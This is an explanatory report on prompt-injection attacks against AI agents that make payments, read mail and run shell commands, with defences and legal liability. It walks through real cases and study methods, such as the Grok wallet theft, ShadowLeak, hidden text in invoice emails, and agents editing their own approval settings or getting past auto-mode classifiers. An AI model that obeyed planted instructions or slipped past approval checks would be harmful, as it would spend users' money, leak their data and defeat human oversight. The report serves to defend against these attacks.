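The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the address in earlier scams. No agent is therefore known to have paid, but some may have, because payments made through the Stripe link wouldn't appear at that address.

Some accounts claim more than this. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in an incident monitor, describes the two campaigns Zscaler found as "resulting in financial losses". The monitor labels the entry as AI-generated and carries a notice that its contents aren't the OECD's official views. Zscaler's conclusion that the test demonstrates "measurable real-world impact" is also too strong, because the test ran in a sandbox.

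### The theft from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026, two months before Zscaler's report, someone took real cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, by getting one AI system to send instructions to another. The wallet was on Bankr, a service whose bot sends and trades cryptocurrency for people who write to it on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

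CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X, although the original message had been deleted by then:

1. Grok's wallet held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights on Bankr.
2. The attacker posted an encoded message to Grok.
3. Grok decoded the message and posted the result as a public reply, which tagged Bankr's bot.
4. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

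Accounts differ on how the wallet got the membership token. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had spotted it there beforehand. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker reportedly sent it. If so, an outsider gave the agent new powers without permission, and a developer who checked the wallet's permissions before the token arrived would not have seen them.

Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000, in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, to about $200,000. The sources that count the tokens agree on the number, so the estimates probably differ because the writers used different token prices. A Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the remaining 20%, about $30,000 to $40,000, was to be discussed with DRB's holders. No bank can reverse a payment on a blockchain, and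 CryptoSlate attributes the recovery to negotiation after the transfer.

The attack on Grok was direct prompt injection, because the attacker wrote to it directly. The attack on Bankr's bot fits the definition of indirect injection, since the bot read the order in Grok's output and the attacker never wrote to it. In the usual indirect attack, though, an agent finds a planted instruction while working on something else, whereas Bankr's bot was waiting for commands from Grok's account. A model that was better at spotting planted instructions might not have helped, because the command came from the account entitled to give it.

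Grok had only written a reply, which Bankr's software turned into a payment. According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of the software had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, because one model might pass an injection to another. The developers didn't carry the rule over when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger block on Grok's account, and 0xDeployer pointed owners to existing settings, including one that stops the bot from acting on replies on X. The block on Grok doesn't cover other chatbots that post in public, which would also get a wallet if they interacted with Bankr.

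### Spending caps

The simplest control on a payment agent is a spending cap, either per payment or over a period such as a month. According to CryptoSlate, a daily or per-payment cap could have reduced or blocked the Grok transfer, depending on the limit the owner set.

Small payment requests fall under most spending caps. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the attackers chose amounts of $1 to $5 for this reason. He told SC Media that such amounts may also be too small to trigger fraud alerts or make users suspicious (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*).

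The caps alone wouldn't necessarily make $3 the better amount for a thief to request. One payment of $5,000 brings in as much as 1,667 payments of $3, so if agents obeyed both requests equally often, the larger one would earn more as long as at least one obedient agent in 1,667 could pay it. Small requests make more sense if large ones lead to refused payments, complaints and closed accounts, so Banker's point about fraud alerts matters as much as the one about limits.

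A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total. Zscaler traced the fake documentation to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. An agent that paid $3 at all ten sites would lose $30 without exceeding a $5 cap. A monthly cap of $100 would stop the agent after 33 such payments, but the cap resets every month, so the loss could reach $1,200 a year if nobody reads the statements.

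Spending caps also limit only each user's loss, not the attacker's total gain. If 10,000 agents each pay an attacker $3, the attacker gets $30,000, and each user's loss is probably too small to make them investigate.

### Approved payees and virtual cards

A list of approved payees can block payments to anyone else, whatever the amount. CryptoSlate recommends that code outside the model check the recipient, amount and timing of every transfer, and either stop any that fall outside the owner's policy or refer them to a person. Bankr already offered lists of approved payees, and one on Grok's wallet would have blocked the theft unless it had included the attacker's address.

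Such a list suits an agent that pays the same ten suppliers every month. It is much less useful for a shopping agent, which users want partly because it can find sellers they don't know. The list can also name a payment company or marketplace instead of the actual seller. If it approves all of Stripe's payment pages, it approves the page that collects $3 for a fake key. Approving all of PayPal likewise approves the PayPal.me link. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, point out that an agent may deal with one marketplace that then chooses among many smaller sellers. The user who approved the marketplace may never learn who supplied the goods.

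A virtual card is a substitute card number that the issuer can limit to one seller, one amount or one purchase. Card networks are building something similar for agents. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Visa launched a service in April 2026 that, among other things, issues stand-in card numbers, called tokens, to companies that run agents.

Card numbers that work only once or in one shop are good protection against theft of the card details, since a thief can do little with them. But an attacker who plants an instruction to pay doesn't need the number, because the agent makes the payment itself with a valid card. If the agent can request a new card for each purchase, it can request one for the attacker's purchase too. A card that the user creates for a named seller and a fixed amount is much safer, though creating it takes most of the work of approving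 the purchase by hand.

### The confirmation step

Banker recommends that a person approve every financial transaction. This check would have stopped both the $3 payments and the Grok transfer if the person had read and understood the request. People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, and even a careful user can approve a bad request if the screen doesn't show what is wrong with it.

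Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes a shopping agent that visits a discount site, where a planted instruction leads it to add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the user's order. The user's screen shows only the total, the agent explains the difference as taxes and fees, and the user approves. Unit 42 developed this scenario with the help of language models and doesn't report testing it, so it illustrates a design flaw but isn't evidence of an attack. The fix is to show the user every item, its price and the recipient, in a list that ordinary software produces from the order itself, because the attacker may control any description the agent writes.

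The confirmation step also makes the agent less useful. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the US law firm Goodwin, acknowledges that asking users to approve the terms before each purchase has this drawback. It suggests a pause for riskier transactions, such as those with unusual merchants or atypical amounts. A $3 fee to an unknown software seller would trigger a pause because of the merchant, but not because of the amount.

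### Signed records of what the user wanted

When an agent buys something, banks and shops also can't tell whether the user wanted the purchase. Several companies have published protocols for payments by agents. Google announced its version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. AP2 uses digitally signed records called mandates. The signature shows who approved a record and reveals any later change to it.

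In version 0.2, released in April 2026, a user can authorise a purchase in advance and then leave. Aviv and colleagues describe the process, which in outline works like this:

1. The agent drafts an *open mandate*, which contains limits such as the permitted sellers and a price range.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows these limits to the user, who approves them.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds a product and the merchant signs the final order.
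4. The agent signs a *closed mandate* for that particular order, using a key that the open mandate names.
5. The merchant and the company that holds the user's payment details check the signatures and compare the order with the limits. If everything matches, the payment goes ahead.

The closed mandates for the order and the payment contain the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed order. Any change to the order changes the hash, so nobody can apply the approval for one order to another. When the user is present, the process is simpler because the user approves the order after the agent has assembled it.

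AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Limits are meant to protect the user instead. If a planted instruction leads the agent to a bad product, the merchant and the payment company still check the order against what the user signed, and the worst-case loss is bounded.

This payment standard limits the agent's powers, which should block the fraudulent $3 licence fee in some cases. If the user has signed a mandate for running shoes from three named shops, the payment fails because the seller isn't on the list. If the mandate covers software tools under $50 from any seller, the payment goes through. The protocol enforces the limits exactly, but the user has to choose limits that exclude the fraud.

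AP2 treats the agent's language model as untrusted, but one of its safeguards relies on that model. A hijacked agent might use a single open mandate to approve several purchases, each within the limits. AP2 forbids the model to sign overlapping purchases until it has receipts showing that the earlier ones were rejected, but a hijacked model might ignore that rule. AP2 also allows the companies that process the payment to reject overlapping purchases, but doesn't require them to. A user who signs a mandate for up to $50 should therefore find out whether anyone outside the agent adds up the payments.

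### Security tests of AP2

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) published the first prompt injection attack on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent that followed the protocol, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it ten times for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary product descriptions, no irrelevant product came first. When they planted an instruction in one product's description, that product came first all ten times, and in six of the ten the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. The signatures remained valid because the attack happened before anyone signed anything.

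Ten successes in ten trials imply a true success rate above about 74%, at 95% confidence, which is strong evidence that the attack usually works on this task. But the test measured only the ranking. In this version of AP2 the user still had to approve the order, and someone who had asked for one brand might have noticed another. A second attack, a direct injection in which a malicious user tried to get other people's data, worked in two of ten trials.

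In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman went further in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. Their attacker is a merchant who controls the text of product listings, while the user and the agent are honest. They used Gemini Flash-Lite models, the default in AP2's sample agents.

| What the merchant's text led the agent to do | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment details | 90% |
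| Put together a valid order that didn't match what the user had seen | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive product because of one claim about stock or the product's lineage | 73.3% |

The third attack uses a claim instead of an instruction, so it falls outside the usual definition of prompt injection and is closer to dishonest advertising, which works on people too. This makes it harder to defend against, because training a model to ignore commands in outside text doesn't help when the text contains no command. The attack worked on all seventeen Google models the researchers tested. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of two models from other companies, so models can apparently learn to resist it. But a shop or bank that receives an order can't check which model produced it.

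Louck and colleagues also found that AP2's limits were missing from part of the sample code. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent sets permitted payees and a price range. The one for purchases with the user present sets no limits, and the software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. This sample presumably relies on the user to check the order. A developer who builds on it gets valid signatures, but if the user approves without looking, the protocol places no limits on the purchase.

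The first attack targets the lookup of payment details, which happens before any order exists, so no mandate covers it. Louck and colleagues fixed this with software that ties each lookup to the current user's session, so even a fully hijacked agent can't request another account's details. To stop the second attack, the software compares the order with the listing that the user saw. In the team's tests, these two checks blocked the attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. The third attack leaves an order consistent with the listing, so the software can only ask the user to confirm spending that the signed request didn't cover. If the user has stated a budget, the software doesn't need to ask about purchases within it. The team designed both the tests and the defence, and an attacker who studied the defence might do better.

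These results fit the split between powers and wording unusually well. The researchers could completely stop attacks that needed a power the agent didn't need for its job, such as looking up strangers' cards, but not attacks that used its main power, choosing a product.

In August, Aviv and colleagues examined AP2 as a whole and listed 48 threats, from planted text in product catalogues to stolen signing keys. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one configuration. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. They conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase matches what the user wanted.

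The ratings themselves deserve less weight than the demonstrations. Each score averages a standard severity score and a sum of ten factors for agent-specific risks, and then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations and not real cases. For planted text that reaches the agent before signing, this gives

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

where high risk starts at 7.0. The researchers set each of the ten factors to 0, 0.5 or 1. If they had set just one of them half a point lower, the score would have been 6.9, a medium risk.

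Coinbase's x402 has by far more traffic than AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol or the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). The paper also tests x402 for properties such as whether an authorisation can be used only once. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that x402 is "not yet fully secure by construction". Flaws of this kind are a separate problem from planted instructions, because even a perfect payment protocol would still carry out a hijacked agent's payment to a fraudster.

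### Who bears the loss in the United States

The trade press often claims that no law covers such payments. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling disputed card payments, says that no US, EU or UK law in force settles whether a consumer has authorised a specific purchase or only the act of shopping, or whether an agent's wrong purchase counts as unauthorised. Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025) describes an "accountability gap".

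For disputes between a user and a bank in the United States, Goodwin describes the legal question as "largely settled", mostly against the user. The outcome depends on how the agent paid.

| Payment | Main rule | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or consumer bank transfer | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The user, because a payment counts as authorised if the user gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions |
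| Credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The user if the agent appeared to have authority, but the merchant if the user can show that goods weren't accepted or delivered as agreed |
| Wire transfer or business payment | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

A user can change the first result by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission, but this helps only with later payments.

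The rules would treat two similar frauds differently. A user whose agent bought the fake $3 licence with a credit card could argue that the seller never delivered a working key. A victim of the PayPal.me text was offered nothing in return, so they would have no undelivered goods to complain about. If the dishonest merchant has disappeared by the time the user complains, another company in the payment chain has to bear the cost.

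Others find the law less clear than Goodwin does. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the US retail banks' trade group, says it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply, and warns that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make". The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that Regulation E provides no clear framework for disputes over agents, such as when one orders the wrong quantity. These sources disagree more about how certain the answer is than about what it would be. Banks benefit from the reading in which the consumer pays, so consumer groups would probably contest it.

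Goodwin's analysis also concerns agents that misjudge what their users want, such as one that books a flight with an impossibly short connection. It doesn't discuss agents hijacked by a stranger. A victim could argue that the stranger made the payment without permission. That argument would be strong if the attacker had stolen the card number and used it themselves. It is weaker if the user's own agent paid with credentials the user had given it, because the rule in Regulation E depends on who received the credentials, regardless of why they used them.

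The Consumer Bankers Association notes that card networks have voluntarily promised cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, which is more than the law requires. That promise may not help here, since the dispute is about whether the payment was unauthorised. The association also expects some agents to avoid card fees by using new payment systems, including ones based on cryptocurrency. These may come with fewer protections, and federal consumer law may not cover some or all cryptocurrency payments. An agent that chooses the cheapest way to pay could therefore give up its user's right to a refund without telling the user.

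### The user against the company behind the agent

The main gap in US law is how to divide liability between the user and the company that provides the agent. Goodwin writes that no payment statute settles this and that courts would have to decide each case on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

In a dispute over a payment caused by prompt injection, the provider can argue that nobody knows how to prevent these attacks completely, as AP2's designers assume. The user can reply that the provider knew of this risk and should therefore have added a cap or a confirmation step. Goodwin advises providers to define the agent's authority precisely, require approval for riskier payments and keep records of what the user saw. Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions and enforce controls that match them.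 A company that follows the network's rules avoids its fines, but customers can still bring claims against the company.

Signed mandates will matter in these disputes, sometimes to the user's disadvantage. If a merchant's text steers the agent to an overpriced product and the user approves the order, the mandate is good evidence that the user authorised it, but it does not record the text that changed the agent's choice. To show what happened, the user would need the agent's logs, which the provider normally holds.

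### The EU and the UK

The EU's current payment law, the second Payment Services Directive, generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, and a payment counts as authorised only if the customer consented to it. Because the directive predates shopping agents, it leaves open whether a user who tells an agent to shop has consented to each purchase. Justt's *The Chargeback Liability Gap* notes that the EU's AI Act has no specific provisions for purchasing agents either, and that the successor to the payments directive could begin to address liability.

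In the UK, banks have to reimburse many people whom a fraudster tricks into authorising a bank transfer. According to a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026), agents fit this scheme badly. If a fraudster deceives an agent, the payment may still be legally authorised, but the user wasn't deceived and made no decision at the time. The scheme also uses standards of human behaviour, such as reasonable care and gross negligence, and it isn't clear whether a careful user loses the protection because a careless agent paid. The post warns that without reform, such losses could fall into a "liability gap", leaving either the consumer or the payment company to absorb them.

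Justt writes that no jurisdiction has passed rules specifically about autonomous purchases by AI. This version of the press claim is more defensible than Chargeflow's because older rules can still determine who pays, as they mostly do between a US user and a bank. Existing rules also apply in the EU and the UK, but how they apply to a hijacked agent is much less certain.

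## Agents that can read and send mail

An agent can cost its user money even if it can't make payments. Companies pay invoices and change suppliers' bank details in response to emails, and scammers already exploit this by writing to staff. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of over a million emails in which the sender posed as companies' chief executives and asked their accounts departments for nearly $50,000. In October 2026, two security companies reported fraudulent emails that also contained hidden text for the agents that read people's mail.

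### Why mail is a special case

An attacker can email an instruction directly to a chosen victim as many times as they like, whereas an attacker who plants one on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit. Nylas, a company that connects software to mailboxes, warns developers in its guide *Prevent prompt injection in email agents* that they don't control the author of any message their agent reads.

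*Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that access to one email account meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta. The agent reads messages from untrusted senders, has access to the private data in the mailbox, and can send that data out by email.

Access to an agent's mail can also give an attacker access to other accounts. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link in an email. According to the essay, an attacker could take over an account by getting the agent to hand over the reset email. A list of the agent's tools would show only a mailbox, but the damage could extend to every account that someone can reset through it. A second login code adds little protection if it arrives in the same mailbox.

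A malicious email can also make an assistant misuse its other tools. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) covers a study in which researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against assistants powered by Google's Gemini, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The attacks included stealing data, streaming video of the user without permission and controlling devices in the home.

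### Four levels of permission

"Mail access" can mean very different powers. In this table, each level adds to the risks of the levels above it.

| What the agent may do | What a followed instruction could do |
|---|---|
| Read | Mislead the user about a message, or leak mail if the agent can make web requests or its answers load images |
| Draft | Put a false statement, private data or the wrong recipient into a reply that the user might send without checking |
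| Send to known contacts | Make a false request in the user's name, or pass private or fraudulent mail to a colleague or customer |
| Send to anyone, or change forwarding rules | Send private mail and password resets to the attacker, and keep copying new mail to them |

At the first level, a summariser could mislead its user about which emails deserve attention and what to do about them (Arntz, 2026, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*). This can be enough for fraud, as the false invoice amount in Forcepoint's summariser test showed.

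Drafting adds little risk if the user reads every draft properly, because nothing leaves the mailbox until the user sends it. At the third level, mail goes out without that check. The attacker still can't receive mail directly, but can exploit the contacts' trust in the user.

Forwarding rules belong at the top level because a single tool call can have a lasting effect. Once the agent creates a rule, the mail service copies each new message to the attacker until someone finds and deletes the rule, even after the user disconnects the agent. Few agents need to change forwarding rules, so developers can usually remove this ability with almost no loss of functionality.

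An agent at any of the four levels could also be able to delete mail. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists deletion among attackers' aims. An agent that can both send and delete could remove its own sent messages, which would make an attack harder to notice. An agent that tidies an inbox can usually move messages to a folder instead of deleting them.

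### The invoice fraud of October 2026

Sublime Security, which sells email protection, observed an invoice fraud on 22 October and published a report on it four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the fraud in detail. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the target company, usually wrote to its financial controller, and included an invented earlier conversation. The emails also offered a 10% discount that would soon expire, to pressure the recipient to pay quickly.

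Each email also contained an instruction that a human reader couldn't see. It told an agent to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's own company. The instruction was meant to get the invoice to people or software that process payments, rather than to make the agent pay or leak data.

The attacker could have written to accounts payable directly. But a message forwarded from the controller's account would look like internal mail, and the staff might assume the controller had approved the invoice. This is the confused deputy problem again, since the agent would be using the controller's authority to pass on a stranger's request.

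Trent doesn't report that any agent obeyed or that any company paid. The forwarding address might not have worked. Many mail systems ignore part of the name in addresses of that format, so the message would arrive only if the company had a mailbox with the remaining name. Trent thinks the attacker researched the targets but doesn't say whether such mailboxes existed.

Sublime Security tested the hidden text on several models. Some never mentioned it, some included it in a summary, and some identified it as an attack and recommended reporting the email. Trent gives no success rate and doesn't say whether the models had a tool for forwarding mail, so these results don't show how often a working mail agent would follow the hidden instructions. LivePI's email tests are better evidence of that because the agent had working tools.

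The fraud needs only the third level of permission, because the recipient is inside the company. It also falls outside the lethal trifecta, since no private data goes to an outsider. The best protection is at the point of payment. Trent recommends that a person approve the payment and call the supplier back to verify it.

Another email-security company, Barracuda, had described a similar approach on 7 October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one email contained a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden text for the assistant. If the person ignored the email, the assistant might still present it as legitimate or urgent. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for a summariser to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task.

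Both attacks work at the lowest level of permission because a person takes the final step. The software developer Apollo Raines told Arntz that people have learned to distrust email but "haven’t learned to distrust their AI assistant". Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino doesn't mention any victims.

Some hidden text in emails is meant for security filters rather than the recipient's agent. Sublime Security also describes a phishing email in which the attacker had copied an unrelated newsletter so that an AI-based filter would judge the message harmless. The company calls attacks on such filters "indirect" and attacks that make an agent act "direct". By the usual definition, though, the October instruction was an indirect injection. Counts of "prompt injection in email" can therefore mix attempts to get past a filter with attempts to control an agent.

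### ShadowLeak and later flaws

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research agent, is the best-documented case of a mail-reading agent leaking data without having to send mail. The security company Radware found the flaw, and its *ShadowLeak* (2025) explains that a user with a connected Gmail account could trigger the attack just by asking for a summary or for research that involved the inbox.

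In Radware's repeated runs, a simple version of the attack worked about half the time. It worked considerably more often after the researchers changed the wording and the web address to look more like ordinary office work. Their perfect record in controlled tests presumably came from an improved version. The leak relied entirely on the agent's ability to make web requests, so a developer who had removed only its ability to send mail wouldn't have stopped it.

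Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware made the flaw public in September. It also warned that the same method could reach data in any other source connected to ChatGPT.

Radware later found a related flaw, ZombieAgent, which used ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services. OpenAI fixed it in December 2025. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that data thefts had already occurred. That claim needs confirmation from a better source, because the monitor overstated the harm from the campaigns that Zscaler found.

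Two more cases became public in January 2026. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (2026), on Simon Willison's Weblog, describes a flaw in the mail assistant Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile email could make the assistant send content from dozens of other emails, including financial and medical messages, to an attacker's online form. Like EchoLeak, the attack sent the data through an image address on an approved domain. Superhuman gave the problem high priority and fixed it.

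SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports the other case, in which the security company Miggo planted an instruction in the description of a calendar invitation. Gemini reads such descriptions to answer questions about the user's schedule, and the instruction could make it expose details of private meetings. The attack no longer works. Outsiders can send invitations as well as emails, so a developer who screens only emails would miss this route.

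These cases show that the flaws were real, but there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft from a user through a mail agent in 2026. *Agentic Email* also reported no known major breach as of mid-February. Thefts could still have gone unnoticed, because a victim of an attack like ShadowLeak would have little evidence of it.

### Limits for mail agents and what they cost

One user described in *Agentic Email* gives an agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection. The agent writes draft replies to a plain text file, so formatting can't hide anything from the reviewer. According to the essay, this setup makes the agent far less capable. If an agent drafts 40 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, its user spends 20 minutes a day on review. The user has to check the recipients and attachments as well as the wording, and will probably become less careful over time.

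The limit also has to apply to the agent's credentials. If they allow sending mail and only the prompt forbids it, an attacker only needs to get the model to ignore that instruction.

Software can check every recipient, including anyone copied, against a list of approved addresses. This would block an email to a stranger however persuasive the planted instruction was. The check should also cover calendar invitations, because they send mail to guests. The drawback is that the user has to approve each new correspondent, which is much more work for a sales team than for someone who writes to the same 30 colleagues.

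Automatically approving anyone who has written to the user would save this work, but it would let an attacker join the list by sending one email. Approving only people the user has personally written to is safer, though the user may have replied to a fraudster.

A recipient list also doesn't check what the agent sends, so it wouldn't have stopped the October invoice if the accounts department was on the list. Dong and colleagues similarly distinguish permission to see data from permission to send it to a particular destination. Under their strictest written privacy rule, the two DeepSeek models they tested disclosed nothing, but the three Claude models disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. Their solution is software that checks the purpose, the destination and each piece of data before a tool call goes ahead. Someone has to write and maintain the software's rules, which is realistic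 for a company but probably not for one person.

Heinzelmann and Port (2025), who tested an AI email client for the security company ERNW, found that its model could process hidden instructions in an email even if the user never interacted with it. Withholding messages from new senders from the agent until the user releases them would prevent most strangers from injecting instructions this way. But the user would then have to sort these messages by hand, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to take over. For a recruiter or a support desk, most of the useful mail comes from strangers.

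This limit depends on the software identifying senders correctly. The email that Barracuda analysed had the same address for sender and recipient, and carried a trusted spam score. A rule that trusts the user's own address would have let it through. Known contacts can also forward a hostile message or lose control of their accounts.

**Separate accounts.** A user can give the agent its own mailbox and forward only the messages it needs. Password resets and bank messages stay in the main account, so the agent can't leak them. The user has to forward messages by hand or maintain forwarding rules, and some contacts have to learn a second address.

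Radware recommends a different separation, with one service account for reading and another for acting. This stops a hijacked reader from sending mail with its own credentials. But if the reader automatically passes its text to the sending agent, the planted instruction may go with it, so a person or a strict filter has to review the text first.

Separate accounts don't help if the agent works in a browser where the user is signed in to everything. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security company Manifold found that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read a user's Gmail and calendar. The attack used a flaw in how Claude for Chrome checked clicks and didn't involve a planted instruction, but it shows that a browser agent can have mail access without a mail tool. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical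 if the user had let the assistant act without asking. A separate browser profile with no access to the main mailbox would keep the agent out, but the user would have to copy over anything the agent needs from an email, such as a booking reference.

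## Agents that can run commands

Keeping a mailbox in a separate browser profile gives little protection against an agent that can run commands on the same computer. As NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* explains, such an agent has the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. So it can often open the files where other programs store their logins.

### What a command line adds

A command line, or shell, lets an agent start almost any program on a computer. The agent can use it to delete files, read stored passwords and keys, install software and contact other machines. If a stored key belongs to a mail account or a payment service, the agent may also be able to send mail or money, even if the developer gave it no tool for either. An agent can do very little with the same shell on an empty machine with no keys and no network.

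An attacker can run commands through a coding agent's shell by planting instructions in rule files, which tell the agent how to work on a project. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports success rates of 41% to 84% for 314 such instructions against Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The assistants changed how the system checks logins, scheduled tasks to run later, and created new user accounts, which would let an attacker use the machine without the agent. The rates are probably high partly because agents are supposed to follow rule files. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also now old.

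Restricting the shell to a list of safe commands is harder than it sounds. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two commercial agent products that their team at IBM attacked in 2025 to find weaknesses. One, an assistant that fixed reported bugs, could run only approved commands, and its developers had also banned some risky options. But several approved commands had little-known features that could start other programs, so the team could still run whatever it wanted.

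### Where coding agents meet outside text

Coding agents read a lot of text by strangers. On GitHub, anyone can open an issue to report a problem with a public project, or a pull request to propose a change to its code. Agents also read documentation, error logs and the notes that come with packages of ready-made code. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack called Agentjacking, in which a fake bug report in the error tracker Sentry tricked agents such as Claude Code and Cursor 85% of the time.

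An attacker can get an agent to run a harmful command without putting the command in the text the agent reads. When NVIDIA's researchers planted an issue with a command to download and run a program, Cursor warned the user and refused. They then hid the download in a package and opened a pull request that added the package to the project. When Cursor was asked to review open pull requests, it installed the package to test the change, and the installation ran the attacker's program. Installing packages is routine in coding, and someone who approves an installation usually doesn't see what it will run.

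More recent tests found lower success rates than those for rule files. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested agents on projects that contained planted instructions. When the user asked for help setting up the project and the instruction was in a configuration file, the attack succeeded in 31.0% of runs against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, 17.1% against OpenCode, also with GPT-5.4, and 5.6% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The software around the model may explain the difference between Codex and OpenCode, but with about 40 runs behind each figure, it could also be chance.

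The rate also varied with how the user worded the request. For the same task, Codex with GPT-5.4 had a rate of 37.5% when the request was vague and full of typos, and 17.5% when it was terse and indirect.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that 7 of 30 ordinary indirect injections worked on Codex with GPT-5.4 and 5 of 30 on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. This small difference may not mean that Claude Code resists injections better, since it also scored much lower on the users' own tasks (36.7%, against 70.0% for Codex).

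### Running without approvals

If an agent asks before each command, the user can refuse a bad one. But a coding task can involve dozens of commands, so many people let the agent run them automatically. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises a month in which Rehberger published a new flaw in an AI tool every day. Rehberger uses the term "AI Kill Chain" for a planted instruction that turns the agent into a confused deputy, followed by a tool call that runs without approval.

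Approval prompts can also fail when they are turned on. Amp and GitHub Copilot could edit their own settings, so a planted instruction could get them to allow further commands without approval. Claude Code asked before running most commands, but a few that it ran without asking could send data out. Some makers fixed the flaws, while others had not done so 90 or 120 days after Rehberger reported them.

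Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review use a classifier to check each command, and the agent stops for approval only if the command looks risky. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf published an attack on both modes called "Friendly Fire". AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (2026) describes how they added files to a copy of geopy, a library for looking up map coordinates, and asked each agent to test the library's security. The altered documentation recommended a script as a routine check. The script started the attacker's program, which the researchers had disguised as a harmless part of the project.

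The agents ran the program without asking. Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it needed no changes to work on GPT-5.5 and two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

According to The Hacker News, the program ran directly on the host machine, without a sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted code). It could therefore have accessed anything the user's account could, although the researchers stopped once it was running. They informed Anthropic and OpenAI, whose disclosure policies don't cover this type of attack. There was no patch, and there were no reports of real attackers using the technique.

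The researchers write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no rate. No attack succeeded in Trajectory Labs' later test of auto mode, but this doesn't contradict their result, because an attack designed to look like part of the job may work where a standard set of attacks fails. Anthropic may also have improved auto mode between the two tests. Auto mode was optional when Milanov and Khlaaf tested it, but Anthropic has since made it the default.

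The AI Now Institute concludes that better models can't fix the problem, and advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run code. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that training can't remove the weakness, but disputes that the weakness rules out using AI for defensive security. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli attributes the danger to setups that combine untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process.

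The experiment supports Mahammadli's narrower conclusion better. An agent that could read the library but not run anything couldn't have started the program. But it would be a less useful security tester, since some faults only appear when code runs. It might also still wrongly report that the library was safe.

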